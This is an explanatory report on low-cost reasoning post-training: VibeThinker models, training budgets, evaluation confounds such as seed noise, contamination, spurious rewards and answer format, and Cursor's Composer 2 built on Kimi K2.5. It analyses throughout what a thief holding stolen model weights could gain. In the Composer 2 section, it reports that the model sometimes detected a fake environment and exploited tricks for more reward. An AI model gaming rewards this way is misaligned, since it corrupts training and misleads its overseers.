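The trainer chooses λ, which sets how strongly the method favours problems with p near 0.5. At p = 0.5, D is 0 and w is 1. With λ = 1, a problem that the model solves in two of eight attempts has p = 0.25, D ≈ 0.131 and w ≈ 0.88. The group kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation, about 0.433 here, so each correct attempt starts with an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73, which the weighting lowers to about 1.52. At one success in eight, w is about 0.73.

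The model's score on the 2025 AIME rose from 4.3% to 74.4%, slightly above the 70.0% of the original DeepSeek-R1, which has over 400 times as many weights. Its score rose from 0.0% to 51.1% on LiveCodeBench and from 16.4% to 46.7% on GPQA-Diamond. The low starting scores make the improvement look larger than it was. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would give about 25%. The base model's 16.4% suggests that it often failed to give an answer the grader could read, and that part of the gain came from fixing this.

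The table summarises the early runs. Its AIME scores are for the 2024 contest, and the best are now only of historical interest.

| Model | Starting model | Training material | GPU-hours | Cost | AIME 2024, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 traces from Gemini | 7 (H100) | about $21 at NovaSky's price | 26.7 → 56.7 |
| Sky-T1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 17,000 traces from QwQ | 152 (H100) | $450 | 16.7 → 43.3 |
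| TinyZero | Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | Countdown puzzles | – | under $30 | – |
| DeepScaleR | Qwen 1.5B, already trained on R1's reasoning | 40,000 problems | 3,800 (A100) | $4,500 | 28.8 → 43.1 |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | mostly public datasets | 3,900 (H800) | $7,800 | 6.7 → 80.3 |

### VibeThinker-3B

The Weibo group published a larger model in June 2026. In *VibeThinker-3B*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a 3-billion-weight model that Alibaba had trained largely on code. They used no new architecture, so the results come from a long series of post-training stages.

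The group first chose mathematics problems with reliable answers and programming problems with reliable tests, then rewrote and combined them to make new ones. The new problems had no known answers, so stronger models attempted each one several times, and the group treated the majority answer as correct. These models, which the report does not name, also wrote several solutions to each problem so that the small model would see different correct approaches. Filters removed repetitive text, badly posed problems, wrong solutions and anything that overlapped with the test sets.

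SFT had two stages. In the first, the model went five times through the full collection, which included mathematics, code, science, ordinary conversation and instruction following. In the second, it went twice through a harder subset, limited to traces of at least 5,000 tokens and to problems that VibeThinker-1.5B had failed in at least six of eight attempts. As before, the group picked saved copies of the model by pass@k and merged them.

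Reinforcement learning then covered mathematics, code and science in turn. The verifier compared final answers in mathematics, ran code against tests, and matched answers or multiple-choice options in science. Before each stage, the group dropped problems that the model always or never solved, since these produce no advantages to learn from.

The group could not simply reuse its VibeThinker-1.5B recipe on the 3-billion-weight model, though the two models are closely related. The earlier model had cost less to train and scored better when the group started with short rollouts and lengthened them later. But cutting off long attempts taught the larger model to reason too briefly, and lengthening the rollouts later did not fully correct this. The group therefore allowed 64,000 tokens from the start.

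After the main mathematics stage, a further stage made the model's reasoning shorter. It moved some reward from long correct answers to short ones and left wrong answers alone. For a correct answer of length Lᵢ, with sᵢ = 1/Lᵢ and s̄ the average of s over the correct answers, the reward became

r′ᵢ = 1 + 0.2 × (sᵢ − s̄) / max|sⱼ − s̄|.

Suppose two attempts are correct, one with 10,000 tokens and one with 20,000. Their values of s are 0.0001 and 0.00005, and the average is 0.000075. Each is 0.000025 from the average, so the short answer gets a reward of 1.2 and the long one 0.8. The average reward for a correct answer is still 1, but the model learns to prefer the shorter solution.

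Training in one subject after another can weaken earlier skills, so the group added a self-distillation stage. It collected correct solutions from the versions of the model produced by the mathematics, code and science stages, and used them as SFT examples for a single model. It favoured solutions to which this model assigned fairly low probability, as measured by the average of −log p over their tokens. The model would learn little from solutions it was already likely to write, and the least probable ones were often faulty. A final round of reinforcement learning rewarded the model for following instructions, such as requests for a certain format or number of items.

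The finished model did very well on contest problems and much less well on scientific knowledge:

| Model | Weights | AIME 2026 | LiveCodeBench v6 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 80.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 62.0 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 85.0 | 87.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | undisclosed | 91.7 | 87.4 | 91.9 |

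The AIME score rises to 97.1% when the model makes 32 attempts at each problem and checks the main claims in each attempt, but that takes far more compute per answer.

Xu and colleagues also tested the model on eight LeetCode programming contests from April and May 2026, long after Alibaba had released the base model. It made four attempts at each of the 32 problems, and 123 of the 128 programs passed every test. Four of the five failures came in one contest, where several larger models also passed 12 of 16, so a single hard problem probably explains most of them. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all 128. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 111, fewer than the tiny VibeThinker-3B, which shows that these contests measure only a narrow part of programming. Raschka notes in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* that the developers did not train VibeThinker-3B to use tools or to work as a programming agent.

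Xu and colleagues hypothesize that the results are uneven because methods of reasoning fit into few weights, while broad knowledge needs many. The GPQA scores partly support this, but Qwen3.5-4B beats VibeThinker-3B by six points on that benchmark with only slightly more weights, so the choice of training data must also account for some of the gap. If the hypothesis is roughly right, someone with a stolen frontier model already has the broad knowledge that is hard to add through cheap training.

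It is hard to say which stages were worth the effort. Raschka points out that the report does not test each stage separately and takes many of the rival models' scores from other publications. The results tables also leave out the Qwen base model, so they don't directly show how much the training improved it. The group did not disclose its GPU-hours or costs. VibeThinker-3B probably cost much more than the $7,800 for VibeThinker-1.5B, and possibly more than $10,000, because it has twice as many weights, went through more stages and trained on much longer rollouts.

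### What the low prices leave out

The cost of VibeThinker-1.5B is easy to rebuild. The 2025 VibeThinker report gives 3,900 GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, and assumes a rental price of $2 an hour:

3,900 × $2 = $7,800.

At the $2.96 per GPU-hour that NovaSky paid for H100s, the same run would cost about $11,500, so a higher rental price alone can push the total over $10,000. The calculation also omits larger costs.

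Alibaba paid to pretrain the Qwen models on trillions of tokens, and these budgets include none of that cost. The omission hardly matters to a thief, because the stolen weights already come from a much more expensive pretraining run.

The budgets also leave out most of the cost of the teacher models. Most of the runs were cheap partly because they copied reasoning from models that another company had already paid to train. Gemini generated the traces for s1, QwQ those for Sky-T1, and unnamed stronger models those for VibeThinker-3B. DeepScaleR and Tina had no teacher during training, but they started from a model that had learned from R1. Xu and colleagues put the post-training of R1 itself at 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 per GPU-hour.

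A thief with a frontier model has a strong teacher. The model can write traces in any quantity, and the thief sees its full reasoning, which some companies hide from their customers. These traces would help train a small model that is cheap to run on a narrow job. They would do much less to improve the stolen model itself, because in s1 and Sky-T1 the student learned skills that its teacher had and it lacked. VibeThinker-3B learned from its own solutions, but only after reinforcement learning had improved the versions that wrote them. A thief who wants to improve the stolen model would also need reinforcement learning.

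Failed and exploratory runs matter more to a thief than either pretraining or teachers. Wang and colleagues, who are unusually open about such runs, spent $9 on their best model but $798 on all the experiments in the paper, about 89 times as much, even though they reused data and recipes from earlier projects and barely searched for good settings. The s1 team's run on all 59,000 examples used 56 times as much computing as its headline run, and NovaSky's $450 figure excludes its disappointing small models. Failed and exploratory runs cost more on a larger model.

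Salaries are probably the largest cost left out of the figures for the small runs. The paper on VibeThinker-1.5B has ten authors. If each spent only one month on it, at an assumed $10,000 per person, their time would cost $100,000, or about 13 times the computing bill. One person can manage a simpler project. Siri's *From Base to Reasoning Model* reports that a single researcher took a base model with a billion weights through four stages of post-training within weeks, on one machine with eight A100s. The model's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, rose from about 2% to 72%. Nearly half of that gain came from the final stage, reinforcement learning, which also needed the most careful tuning to avoid running out of memory.

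Siri followed an open recipe with open datasets and training software. The other teams had similar help. Nearly all worked with Qwen2.5, a model family that thousands of people had already used, and several relied on free software that supported it. A thief can use the public datasets and the general lessons, but must first make the software work with an undocumented model. The public runs can't be used to estimate the cost of that step, because their starting models were ready to train.

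Model size affects the cost most. Based on figures in the 2025 VibeThinker report, post-training R1 took 38 times as many GPU-hours as post-training VibeThinker-1.5B, and Xu and colleagues attribute their low cost directly to their model's small size. The under-$10,000 runs are good evidence that a small team can train a small specialist model. They provide little evidence about what reinforcement learning would cost on a stolen model with hundreds of billions or trillions of weights, where a single run needs far more hardware.

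## Tests of whether cheap reasoning training carries over to other tasks

The cheap training runs on Qwen models produced large reported gains, mostly on a few mathematics contests. A higher score may reflect better reasoning, but it can also come from chance, from problems the model saw in pretraining, or from a change in how it writes its answers. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tried to separate these causes, and some also tested whether training on mathematics helps with other tasks.

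### Chance on small tests

A language model chooses each token partly at random, and a number called the seed fixes those choices. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion weights on the same mathematics tests under 20 seeds. Changing only the seed gave scores with standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points, and the 30-problem AIME was among the worst affected tests. Moving a model to different computers changed its AIME score by up to 8 points. Different testing software changed the score of a 7-billion-weight version of s1.1 from 22.2% to 17.7%. They recommend averaging scores over at least ten seeds.

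It then retested published models in this way. DeepScaleR scored 37.0% on the 2024 AIME, not the 43.1% its developers reported, and its starting model scored 28.7%. The gain was therefore 8.3 points instead of 14.3. The standard deviations across ten seeds were 6.6 and 4.8, so the standard error of the difference is

√(6.6²/10 + 4.8²/10) ≈ 2.6 points.

A gain of about three standard errors is unlikely to be due to the choice of random seeds. DeepScaleR also improved on the 2025 AIME, from 22.3% to 30.3%, but most of the other reinforcement learning runs from the same starting model produced no meaningful improvement.

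Reinforcement learning did better when it started from base models. SimpleRL-Zoo, a public set of such runs, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 76.9% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. But Alibaba's finished version of that model scored 82.9%, so anyone who already had it would have gained nothing by repeating the SimpleRL-Zoo run.

The gains from SFT on a stronger model's reasoning carried over well to a newer contest. s1.1, with 7 billion weights, scored 19.0% on the 2024 AIME and 21.0% on the 2025 AIME, while the finished Qwen model it started from scored 12.3% and 7.3%. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that SFT generalises better than reinforcement learning. Their evidence comes from new mathematics problems, and the SFT models had the advantage of a strong teacher.

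### Remembered problems and random rewards

Averaging over seeds does not help if a model has already seen the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and counted how often they reproduced the rest word for word:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
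| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the cut-off text alone. The pattern is hard to explain unless the pretraining text contained many of the older problems, often with solutions. Scores on the 2025 AIME, such as VibeThinker-1.5B's, are less likely to be inflated this way because Alibaba released Qwen2.5 before that contest.

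A model that remembers a test should score well on it before any further training, so contamination alone need not inflate the gain. Experiments with meaningless rewards suggest that it sometimes does. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepScaleR's problems but replaced the usual verifier with worse ones. After 300 steps its MATH-500 score had risen by:

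- 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers
- 24.1 points with rewards only for answers that matched a chosen wrong one
- 21.4 points with rewards assigned by a coin toss
- 13.8 points with rewards for putting any answer in a box, the LaTeX command that mathematicians use to mark a final result

The same flawed rewards mostly failed on Llama and on Ai2's OLMo 2, and sometimes lowered their scores. They also did little for Qwen on the 2025 AIME, changing its score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

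Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the improvement must come from the training rule and the model's existing behaviour. Shao and colleagues trace part of it to clipping, the limit that GRPO places on each update. Let r be a token's new probability divided by its old one. With the common limit of 0.2, GRPO stops pushing the probability up once r exceeds 1.2 and stops pushing it down once r falls below 0.8. Between these limits, random rewards push the probability up and down equally often, so the effects cancel out. Outside them, the only remaining pushes are those that move r back towards the range.

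For a token with an old probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6. The model can reach both, so there is no bias in either direction. For a token at 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. Because no probability can exceed 1, the token can still get the upward push at the lower limit but never the downward push at the upper one. Random rewards therefore tend to make likely tokens even likelier, which helps if the model's usual approach is good.

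Researchers disagree about which habit this strengthens in Qwen. Shao and colleagues think it is reasoning in Python code without running the code. Qwen solved 60.9% of MATH-500 problems when it did this and 28.0% when it did not, and training with flawed rewards raised the share of answers that used such code from 65% to over 90%. Wu and colleagues argue that training instead helps Qwen retrieve remembered answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, adds the possibility that strong models of any family can improve under random rewards, and treats the question as open. Remembered answers cannot be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained an OLMo 2 model with random rewards, using random tokens instead of questions. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve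 a mathematics problem, even though there was no real problem to remember.

Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic expressions of five or ten steps, which no pretraining collection could have contained. They used 700 of each length for training, keeping 300 for validation. The reward rose from 0 to 1 as the answer approached the true value. The model improved steadily with accurate rewards. Random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly ruined its performance. Reinforcement learning with a working verifier can therefore produce real improvement, but MATH-500 scores for Qwen2.5 are poor evidence of how much.

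### From mathematics to other tasks

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of transfer in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*. They started from Qwen3-14B-Base, which has 14 billion weights, and trained it in two ways on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, they trained it on the correct solutions generated by the larger Qwen3-32B. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem, rewarded correct answers and stopped after 140 steps.

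They then tested the models on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks (science, programming, planning and medical exams), and on tasks that need little reasoning. The last group covered questions about a passage, common sense about time, instruction following and the detection of false statements. Each figure below averages four tests:

| Test group | Before training | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
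|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning needed | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning tasks, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.

SFT and reinforcement learning improved the model's mathematics about equally, but SFT made it much worse at other tasks. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the score fell from 69.2% to 42.3% after SFT and rose slightly to 70.0% after reinforcement learning. The SFT model had learned to reason at length and did so even when the task called for a short letter. When a user asked for a resignation email, for example, it filled its response with words such as "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively".

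Some of the loss probably reflects a change in how the model answers rather than lost knowledge. After SFT, the model scored only 2.3% on HaluEval, a test of detecting false statements, although guessing between two options should score about 50%. It presumably stopped giving answers that the grader could read. The training settings may also have contributed to the loss, since the SFT run used a learning rate 50 times higher than the reinforcement learning run.

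Huan and colleagues also tested published models, using a "transferability index" that divides the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics:

TI = 100 × (gain elsewhere) / (gain in mathematics).

All nine SFT models had a negative index on tasks that need little reasoning, while five of the six reinforcement learning models had a positive one. But all six reinforcement learning models began as base models, which had a lot of room to improve on tasks such as following instructions. Seven of the nine SFT models began as finished models, which already did these tasks well, so their scores had more room to fall. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about how reinforcement learning would affect a finished model.

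The index also gives great weight to tests with low starting scores. In the experiment on the 14-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning raised the score on CoQA, a reading comprehension test, from 10.0% to 28.2%. This 182% relative gain makes up about 88% of the total relative gain on the four tests that need little reasoning. A capable model that starts at 10% on simple reading questions has probably been answering in the wrong format.

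Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much a change in answer format can contribute to a score gain. Many of the programs that extract a model's answer for scoring look first, or only, inside a LaTeX box. Mathematics training teaches models to use the box, so a base model that ends with "The correct answer is B" can lose a mark that the trained model gets for the same answer.

Lyu tested four published pairs of 7-billion-weight models, from before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, on multiple-choice questions in other subjects. With graders copied from public code, the average gain was 22.5 points. With a single grader that accepted any clearly stated answer, boxed or not, the gain on the same outputs was 4.0 points, so 82% of the apparent gain came from answer format. When language models graded the responses instead, that share was 77%. Explicitly asking for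 a boxed answer reduced the share only from 82% to 79%. However, a 32-billion-weight pair trained with a different recipe showed almost no format gain.

Lyu did not regrade the experiments by Huan and colleagues, so the 82% does not directly apply to them. Their finding that reinforcement learning preserves other skills is still good evidence, since a better answer format can't consistently hide a large loss across twelve tests. Their evidence that mathematics training improves unrelated skills is much weaker. A real gain of about four points would be useful but small, and a short instruction about answer format requires no training. In a related comparison of published reinforcement learning results with official scores, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that several papers had underestimated the untrained models, which made the training look more effective.

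### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Even a real gain may come from making existing skills more reliable. Researchers usually study this with pass@k. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@100 of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%. In practice, researchers draw n attempts, of which c are correct, and estimate pass@k as

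1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. They then average over all the problems in a test.

A model's average score can rise even as it gets worse at some problems. Suppose a base model solves one of a test's two problems 30% of the time and the other 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 has risen from 16% to 45%, but its average pass@100 has fallen from about 93% to 50%. The trained model is much better for someone who wants one answer, though the base model can solve more problems given many attempts.

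Yue, Chen and colleagues reported in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) that base models overtook models trained with reinforcement learning when each was allowed many attempts per problem. The base models could already produce the trained models' solutions, and the range of solutions often narrowed as training went on. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Distillation did extend the range, because the student could copy methods from its teacher.

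Retests by Hochlehnert and colleagues show a similar contrast on a small scale. On the 2024 AIME, DeepScaleR beat its starting model by 9.0 points with one attempt per problem but only 0.2 points with ten. The advantage of s1.1, which learned from a teacher, grew from 5.7 to 13.5 points. On the 2025 contest, however, DeepScaleR kept a small lead at ten attempts, and the group found no consistent loss of variety in the trained models. Ten attempts are also too few to test Yue and colleagues' claim about much larger numbers of attempts.

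The main reply is the ProRL paper, by Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025). It reports that much longer reinforcement learning let a model solve tasks that its base model failed even with many attempts, according to a summary in *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In the clean arithmetic test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also ended up doing better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Llama 3.1 8B did not manage this with the same training, so the outcome depends on the starting model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026) supports ProRL's position.

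In September 2026, Sun and colleagues tested how much of a trained model's advantage its base model could recover through better search. They used pairs of base and trained models from SimpleRL-Zoo and gave the base model various ways of choosing tokens, restarting and branching, with budgets of 1 to 16 attempts. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-7B, they first compared the two models under 24 sampling methods, applying each method to both. The base model matched the trained one under none of the methods with up to four attempts, 2 with eight attempts, and 13 with sixteen.

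They then looked for a rule that links the number of attempts each model needs for the same score:

N_base ≈ α × (N_trained)^β.

The value of α varies by model, and β was about 0.6 on MATH-500. If α were 3, the base model would need three attempts to match one by the trained model, but only about 16 to match 16, so the advantage of training would disappear as the number of attempts grew. Across four tests, the rule's predictions for Qwen2.5-7B were off by an average of 3.4 points, and it worked about as well on models from other families.

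The exact form of the rule matters less than the general result, because a much simpler prediction, which used the base model's answers when it always picks the most likely token, was about as accurate. The rule's average error also rose to 5.0 points when the researchers allowed 64 attempts (256 on the AIME). Still, the comparison of sampling methods is good evidence that SimpleRL-Zoo mainly made good answers easier to obtain. The study did not include long training like ProRL's, so it does not contradict ProRL's result.

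Both sides can be right about their own experiments. A base model that catches up at large k did not need training to reach those answers, but this doesn't show what a longer run would add. A base model that fails 100 times may still have a small chance of success. If its chance of success per attempt is 0.01%, pass@100 is only about 1%, so the problem looks almost the same as one it can never solve. Training that raises this chance to 30% would look like a new ability in one study and better sampling in another.

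When k is very large, a model can also solve problems by lucky guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have about a 64% chance of including the right one. Lucky guesses are less of a problem in programming tests, because a random program almost never passes.

### Training for one narrow skill

Someone who wants a model for a single skill can ignore much of the dispute over whether training adds new skills or brings out existing ones. A model that solves a company's scheduling problem 2% of the time needs 100 attempts for an 87% chance of at least one success. If training raises its success rate to 50%, it needs three attempts for an 87.5% chance. The trained model needs about 33 times fewer attempts in either case.

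The difference is even greater when nobody can check the answers once the model is deployed. A pass@100 of 87% is useful if a program can pick out the correct attempt, as software tests often can. Otherwise the user has to rely on a single answer or the most common one, and a model that is right 2% of the time is of little use. Reinforcement learning needs a verifier only for the practice problems, so the trained model can then work on similar problems whose answers nobody knows.

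Fresh practice problems matter more for such a skill than transfer to other subjects. In *Frontier Learning*, Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026) trained models on one kind of puzzle, mathematics or graph problem at a time, using a program that could generate endless examples. Their method keeps moving to problems that the model solves sometimes but not always. A problem's priority is 1 − s, where s is the share of the model's attempts that succeed, or 0 if none succeed. Two successes in eight attempts give a priority of 0.75, while eight successes or none give 0. The method also makes small changes to the current difficulty settings to find harder problems as the model improves.

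Training on problems generated by a program beat training on a fixed set across five tasks and three model families. In long runs on the Dice task, it reached a score of 71.8, while a comparison run levelled off at 33.3. The test problems came from difficulty settings that the models had not trained on, so memorization cannot explain the scores. But few commercial tasks have a program that can generate unlimited problems with known answers, and writing one may cost more than the training.

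A more serious limit is how much a finished model can still improve. Shao and colleagues found that models their developers had already trained with reinforcement learning improved very little under nearly any reward, including rewards for correct answers. They tested the models on standard mathematics, so the result does not rule out gains on a task the developer neglected.

The choice of task therefore matters more than the choice of algorithm, and a thief can test candidate tasks before paying for training. The best candidates are tasks that the stolen model solves sometimes but not reliably. Thirty problems are too few to measure its success rate well. At a 50% success rate, the choice of problems alone gives a standard error of about 9 percentage points with 30 problems, compared with 2.5 with 400.

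## Cursor's Composer 2: a coding model trained from open Kimi weights

Cursor sells a code editor in which AI agents write and change software. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, a coding model trained from the published weights of Kimi K2.5, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2.5 is an MoE model with 1.04 trillion weights, more than 30 times as many as the Qwen models behind s1 and Sky-T1, and it uses 32 billion of them for each token. Moonshot had already trained it to work as a programming agent, although Cursor calls it a base model. Composer 2 is therefore good evidence of what an outside company can add to a large finished model, even on a task the original developer cared about.

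Cursor did not mention Kimi at the launch. According to Dataconomy, a user noticed on 19 March that the model's identifier pointed to Kimi. Moonshot congratulated Cursor and, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, described Cursor's use of the model as part of an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor thus had the developer's consent and professional help with running the model, neither of which a thief would have.

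### Why Cursor chose Kimi K2.5

In *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the Cursor Research Team compares three open-weight models on three tests:

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | GLM-5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of code libraries (higher is better) | 83.2% | 79.2% | 68.9% |
| Error in reconstructing an edited file (lower is better) | 86 | 92 | 66 |
| Loss on Cursor's own code, in millions (lower is better) | 13.81 | 14.11 | 11.75 |

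The knowledge questions came from sessions in which an earlier Composer model had to read a library's source code or search the web. In the file test, the model read a long series of edits and had to write out the resulting file. The loss is a total for Cursor's private codebase, and a low loss means the model predicted the code well.

DeepSeek V3.2 scored best on two of the three tests. Aman Sanger, a co-founder of Cursor, wrote at the time that Kimi K2.5 was the strongest on this kind of predictive test, but in the published table DeepSeek's loss is 15% lower than Kimi's. The research team says it chose Kimi for its strong overall performance and for practical reasons, such as how efficiently the model ran on Cursor's systems. A thief has to work with whatever model was stolen, even if it is poorly suited to the available hardware.

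The team looked for knowledge and memory in the candidates. It ignored their scores as programming agents because reinforcement learning can change those skills drastically.

### Continued pretraining on code

Cursor first trained Kimi on a large body of text, mostly code. Most of the compute went to passages of 32,000 tokens. A shorter phase used passages of up to 256,000 tokens to prepare the model for long sessions, and the stage ended with a brief round of SFT on selected coding tasks. Cursor also added layers that predict several tokens ahead. The main model can check a batch of predictions faster than it can write the same tokens one by one, so users get answers sooner.

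Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, explained the purpose of continued pretraining in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. The model learns about code libraries and common patterns, but it does not learn to tell correct code from incorrect code, because it is only predicting the next token. Reinforcement learning then pushes it towards code that works. Cassano said the continued pretraining was almost the scale of pretraining itself.

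During this stage, the loss on Cursor's codebase fell log-linearly: each doubling of the amount of training lowered it by about the same amount. Each further improvement of the same size therefore took twice as much additional training as the one before.

A lower loss matters only if it leads to a better agent, so Cursor tested whether it does on a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. It gave three copies small, medium and large amounts of continued pretraining, then gave each the same SFT on a small dataset and the same reinforcement learning. Copies with a lower loss after SFT earned a higher reward after a fixed number of reinforcement learning steps. Cursor concludes in Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* that better base knowledge "reliably" produces a better agent.

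Three copies of one model are limited evidence for such a strong claim. Even if loss and reward were unrelated, the three results would fall in the expected order one time in six. The test also stopped after a fixed number of steps, so the copies with less continued pretraining might have caught up later. Still, the finding is plausible, and it suggests that a team with a large body of relevant code should not rely on reinforcement learning alone. Adding continued pretraining makes the work more expensive, partly because LoRA works poorly for it at this scale. Cursor updated every weight in the model during reinforcement learning as well.

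### Reinforcement learning in copies of Cursor sessions

A rollout for Composer 2 was an entire programming session, whereas in the mathematics runs on Qwen it was one written answer. The model received a request and a codebase, and could read and edit files, run commands, and search the code and the web. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the hosting company Fireworks AI, who worked with Cursor on the training, told Sequoia Capital that a session might take 50 turns and last five to ten minutes or more. The reward depended on whether the code was correct, was concise and followed good engineering practice. Cassano declined to give details of the reward when the interviewer asked.

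Cursor made these sessions as close to its real product as it could. The model used the same harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands, and Cursor ran a duplicate of its production servers to support it. Cassano said that the model could sometimes detect a fake environment and would then try tricks that earned more reward there. Training in a poor copy can therefore teach a model habits that are useless or harmful in real work.

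The learning rule was a variant of GRPO that left out the division by the standard deviation. A small calculation shows why. Suppose all eight rollouts solve a task, but one gets a reward of 0.98 instead of 1 because of a minor fault in style. The average is 0.9975, so the faulty rollout has an advantage of −0.0175. The standard deviation is only 0.0066, and dividing by it gives

−0.0175 / 0.0066 ≈ −2.65.

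A rollout that failed outright while the other seven succeeded would also get −0.875 / 0.331 ≈ −2.65. With the division, the model would learn as much from a trivial fault as from a complete failure.

Cursor also penalised effort, so that the model would answer easy requests quickly. The penalty is

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q)),

where x combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns, and Cursor sets k and q. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for illustration, C is 2 at x = 3, 4 at x = 8 and 6 at x = 15. The first 3 units of effort cost as much as the next 5 or the 7 after those. Extra work is thus expensive on a short task and fairly cheap on a long one.

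Another difficulty is that a long session can exceed the amount of text a model can hold at once. When Composer 2 reaches its limit, it summarizes its work and continues from the summary. Cursor applied the final reward to both the summaries and the rest of the session, so the model learned which information it would need later. Cassano said the model holds 200,000 tokens at a time but can work through millions this way.

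Cursor ran this training asynchronously, with some GPUs constantly running sessions while others updated the weights. The simplest method is to finish all the sessions before each update, but Dzhulgakov says that would leave half the hardware idle at any moment. With asynchronous training, the weights may change several times before a session ends, so the model learns from the behaviour of a slightly older version of itself. Cursor limited this mismatch by sending out new weights often, even in the middle of a session.

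An MoE model makes the mismatch worse. For each token, Kimi's routing component picks 8 of 384 experts in a layer. The software that runs sessions and the software that trains the model round their arithmetic slightly differently, which can change which expert ranks eighth. Training would then adjust an expert that played no part in the answer. To prevent this, the session software recorded its choice of experts and the training software reused it, except where the recorded choice looked implausible.

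### How much the training improved Kimi K2.5

*Composer 2 Technical Report* includes scores for Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's harness and, for the two public tests, the scores that Moonshot published:

| Test | Kimi K2.5, Cursor's harness | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's figure | Composer 2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 | 25.3 |
| Terminal-Bench (tasks on the command line) | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 | 14.4 or 10.9 |
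| SWE-bench Multilingual (bugs in public projects) | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 | 8.6 or 0.7 |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 8.6 points higher than Kimi K2.5 when both ran in Cursor's harness, but only 0.7 points higher than the score Kimi's developer reported. Much of the 8.6-point gain probably came from learning to use Cursor's tools. Composer 2 had spent its whole reinforcement learning stage in Cursor's harness, while Kimi had not used its tools before the test. Other models also scored lower in Cursor's harness than in their developers' own tests. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 2.0 points and GLM-5 dropped 6.4, compared with 7.9 for Kimi. The remaining 0.7-point gain is much smaller than the differences a change of harness can cause.

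Scores inside a particular product are the right measure for someone who needs a model to work there, and the gain in those scores is real whatever its source. To judge whether Cursor made Kimi a better programmer, it is fairer to compare each model's best scores. By that measure, months of work by a well-equipped company barely improved Kimi at fixing isolated bugs in public projects, a skill Moonshot had already trained. On Terminal-Bench, however, Composer 2 still scored 10.9 points above Moonshot's figure for Kimi.

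CursorBench shows the largest gain, but it is Cursor's own test. Its tasks come from real sessions by Cursor's engineers. The median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, and its description is only 390 characters long. Public tests use old code that models may have seen in training, a problem CursorBench largely avoids because it is private. It also measures what Cursor's customers want more realistically than public tests do.

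The disadvantage is that Cursor wrote the test, trained the model and used the test to guide its work throughout. Nobody outside Cursor can repeat the measurement, and a model trained to suit Cursor has an advantage over its rivals. Keeping such a test separate from the training data is also difficult. According to Handy AI's *Model Drop*, an old copy of Cursor's codebase accidentally ended up in the training data of Grok 4.5, a later model that Cursor helped to train, and Cursor withdrew that model's CursorBench scores.

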